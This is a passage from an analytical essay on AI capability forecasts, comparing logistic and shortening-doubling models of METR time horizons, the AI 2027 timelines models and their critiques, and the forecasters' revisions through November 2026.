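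Their argument depends on technologies multiplying one another's effects. In simplified form, capability at time x is a product of k logistic curves, with inflection points spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) σ(x − 2α) … σ(x − kα)

Taking logs turns the product into a sum. Each technology adds about 1 to the growth rate before its inflection point and almost nothing afterwards. With three technologies, the growth rate starts at 3, then falls to 2, 1 and zero. Ge and colleagues prove that, when α is at least 2, the product stays between fixed bounds around this path. A series can thus grow roughly exponentially for a long time even though every technology behind it levels off, so a long record of growth doesn't guarantee that growth will continue.

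The simplified model implies a gradual slowdown, however, while growth in METR's series sped up. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem by letting reasoning arrive late:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Both "base" and "reasoning" are logistic curves. The term in brackets equals 1 until the first reasoning model, after which it can rise steeply even as the base levels off. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

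The forecast with two components had a higher ceiling than the single logistic curve. Both components were past their inflection points by July 2026, so each was more than halfway to its maximum. Better base models could at most double the time horizon, and better reasoning could at most double it again. METR's old trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 5 hours by that month, which puts the ceiling at no more than about 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of 40 hours is twice that, although the figure is rough and METR measured Astra on different tasks.

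Ge and colleagues presented their work as a rival hypothesis rather than a forecast. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, and called continued exponential growth plausible too. In their model, growth stops only if no further breakthrough occurs, and they left it to others to judge whether one would. If growth continues, a defender of the model can explain it by adding a third technology. That explanation may be reasonable, but it means the model can't forecast a slowdown without a separate forecast of inventions.

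### AI 2027 and ever-shorter doublings

*AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the models behind that date. The models forecast when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

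The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in March 2025. They set the first doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They chose this as a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about 7 months and recent figures of 2.5 to 3.5 months, which were based on less data.

Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%. If the doublings get shorter, then

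time for n doublings = 4.5(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028.

The forecasters also had to estimate the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, the formula gives these dates.

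| Time horizon required | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | August 2027 | December 2028 | February 2031 |
| 10 years of work | April 2028 | April 2031 | March 2039 |

In the full simulations, AI also speeds up the research that produces it. Both forecasters' medians were 2027, but the ranges were wide, and Lifland's ran from 2025 to 2039. With factors outside the models included, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

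#### Whether doublings get easier

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons to expect doubling times to shorten. First, the doubling time METR measured had been shorter since 2024 than over the whole period. Second, they thought that for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, although they were unsure whether this would carry over to AI.

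The AI Futures Project also argues that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which an exponential never does. One reader, a physicist, objected that curves that become infinite at a finite date are "unphysical".

The logical argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the doublings are already getting shorter. A measured time horizon becomes infinite once the success rate stops falling as tasks get longer, and that could happen abruptly after years of steady exponential growth. The argument also gives no date for this.

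The choice of curve matters more than the data. Suppose METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, and that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten years. If the doubling time is constant, the lower measurement would push back the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by 27 months. If each doubling is faster than the last, the delay would be only 4 months, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each takes a few weeks.

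### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

The blogger titotal criticised both of Lifland and Jurkovic's models in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One criticism was that the option labelled "exponential" wasn't exponential, because the simulation sped up growth as AI took over more of the research. Even a forecaster who put all the weight on that option would have assumed a change of pace.

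The second model starts from a logistic curve for scores on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to close a series of remaining gaps. Another criticism was that the RE-Bench forecasts included adjustments on top of the curve, which readers could easily miss. titotal also thought the whole exercise too complicated.

The authors agreed that they should have explained the first two points more clearly, and awarded titotal a $500 bounty for finding problems. They also accepted that it might be better to leave out RE-Bench. But they defended the model's complexity, arguing that a forecaster should make a best guess about every factor that matters. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they say some of the criticisms helped them develop a replacement.

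The defence has some merit, because leaving AI's effect on research out of a forecast means assuming it is zero. But every added factor needs a number, and many of these numbers were guesses. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

They also disclosed a mistake in how the code handled AI's effect on research. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the figure halfway should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Correcting it made the model's median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. The mistake would not have been visible on a chart of past time horizons, because nearly all of its effect was in the future.

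### The shortening curve against later models

Lifland and Jurkovic modelled 80% time horizons. The table uses METR's 50% figures, which are easier to compare and had been doubling at about the same rate. Each curve starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon of 56 minutes. The measurements are the ones used earlier, from Cotra for the Claude models and from Faisal for GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Measured | 4.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | Constant 4.5 months | Constant 6.75 months |
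|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 5 hours | 4.1 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.3 hours |
| February 2026 | about 12 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| September 2026 | about 40 hours | 29 hours | 16 hours | 6.1 hours |

The curve with a shortening doubling time was the most accurate on all three dates, but was still too low each time. In the first year it was barely distinguishable from a curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but by September it was 1.9 times as high. Using 4.5 months instead of 6.75 made a bigger difference, a factor of 2.6. So Lifland and Jurkovic gained more from giving weight to recent data than from assuming further acceleration.

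The measurements don't establish that the doublings are getting shorter. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives 32 hours for September, slightly closer to the measured value than the shortening curve. By then, the shortening curve's doubling time had fallen to 2.7 months, but METR still estimated about 3.6 months in its November update. The two curves will soon be easier to tell apart, since for December 2027 the shortening curve gives over 6,000 hours, or about three years of work, and the constant one gives under 600.

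The forecast looked worse in August 2025, when GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. The shortening curve gave 35 minutes and METR's old trend gave 26. One commenter on tdo's post called the result strong evidence against the shortening curve. The commenter was using the *AI 2027* chart, on which the curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, far above the 80 minutes or so that Lifland and Jurkovic's central values give for that date.

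The difference between the formula and the published chart still mattered in autumn 2026. Naam finds that the 80% time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google. They were also about three times as long as Naam's own estimates for METR's tasks, which were roughly 6 and 9 hours. The formula's central values give 7.7 hours for September, which is between those two estimates. The formula has therefore done well on METR's tasks, unlike the published chart, but both were far too high for real work.

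### Grading the predictions for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%.

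Such a percentage compares actual progress with predicted progress. For example, another commenter on tdo's post noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted 85% by the end of August 2025, and the actual best score that month was 75%. That is 11 points of progress out of a predicted 21, or about half the predicted pace.

The combined figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo's main methods, which average over categories of prediction, gave 58–66% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. They did not compare the scenario with a plain exponential. Progress at 65% of a very fast predicted pace could still be closer to the scenario than to the old trend.

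They also calculated that, at 65% of the predicted pace, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, rather than during 2027 as in the scenario. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay this further, before accounting for AI's own contribution to research.

### Forecast revisions up to November 2026

The forecasters chose later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026. In May 2025, after feedback on the models, Lifland moved the median of the time-horizon model from 2027 to 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both original models that December.

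The new model's main milestone was an automated coder, reached when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

The group then reduced its reliance on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend should speed up, and their answers could lead to vastly different dates. Both problems are among the main difficulties with the 2025 model.

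They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The method finds how long uplift minus 1 takes to double and extrapolates the trend. For example, if engineers go from 1.5 times their unaided speed to 2 times, uplift minus 1 doubles from 0.5 to 1. The forecasts became only slightly earlier that month.

The largest revision came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. AI roughly meets this standard when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that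 AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. From this they inferred that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The figure is close to what METR's central estimate of 1.9 gives:

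1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model. If METR's very uncertain estimate is right, a model built to include AI speeding up its own development still underestimated how soon that effect would become large.

To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But the filter keeps fewer than one simulation in 25, so the result depends on the extreme tail of a model that had given this acceleration a low probability. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

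Several simpler methods gave later dates without assuming that AI would speed up progress any further. Extending the recent pace of improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and employees' own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. Most of the case for 2027 therefore comes from a higher current pace, which would be enough even if it never rose again.

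### What forecasters could have known beforehand

In April 2025, forecasters already had good reason to expect time horizons to grow faster than their long-run average rate. Reasoning models had been out for seven months, and developers were expanding the training of AI agents. METR's data since 2024 showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and SWE-bench Verified implied 2.5 months. Each series was short, but together they justified giving substantial weight to a faster constant pace.

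The case for ever-shorter doubling times was much weaker. It required evidence either that longer tasks were becoming relatively easier for AI or that AI was substantially speeding up research. The difficulty curve that Nguyen and Fithian later fitted shows no sign that doublings in task length get easier above 30 minutes, but it doesn't cover tasks of a month or more, where Lifland and Jurkovic's argument mainly applies.

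Jurkovic could only guess that AI assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. Even in 2026, well-informed forecasters expected modest effects. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold that year. Most of the information that might have justified a larger estimate was inside the AI companies.

The best advance evidence of a slowdown came from budgets rather than the shape of the curve. Developers could multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every few months only while it was a small part of the total. A forecaster in 2025 could have worked out that this source of growth would soon weaken, much as Lohn and Musser had done for training compute as a whole. That would have justified forecasting a lower growth rate from 2026 on, with a wide range, but not a ceiling of 3.4 hours. METR's data showed no slowdown by November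 2026, perhaps because better algorithms had compensated.
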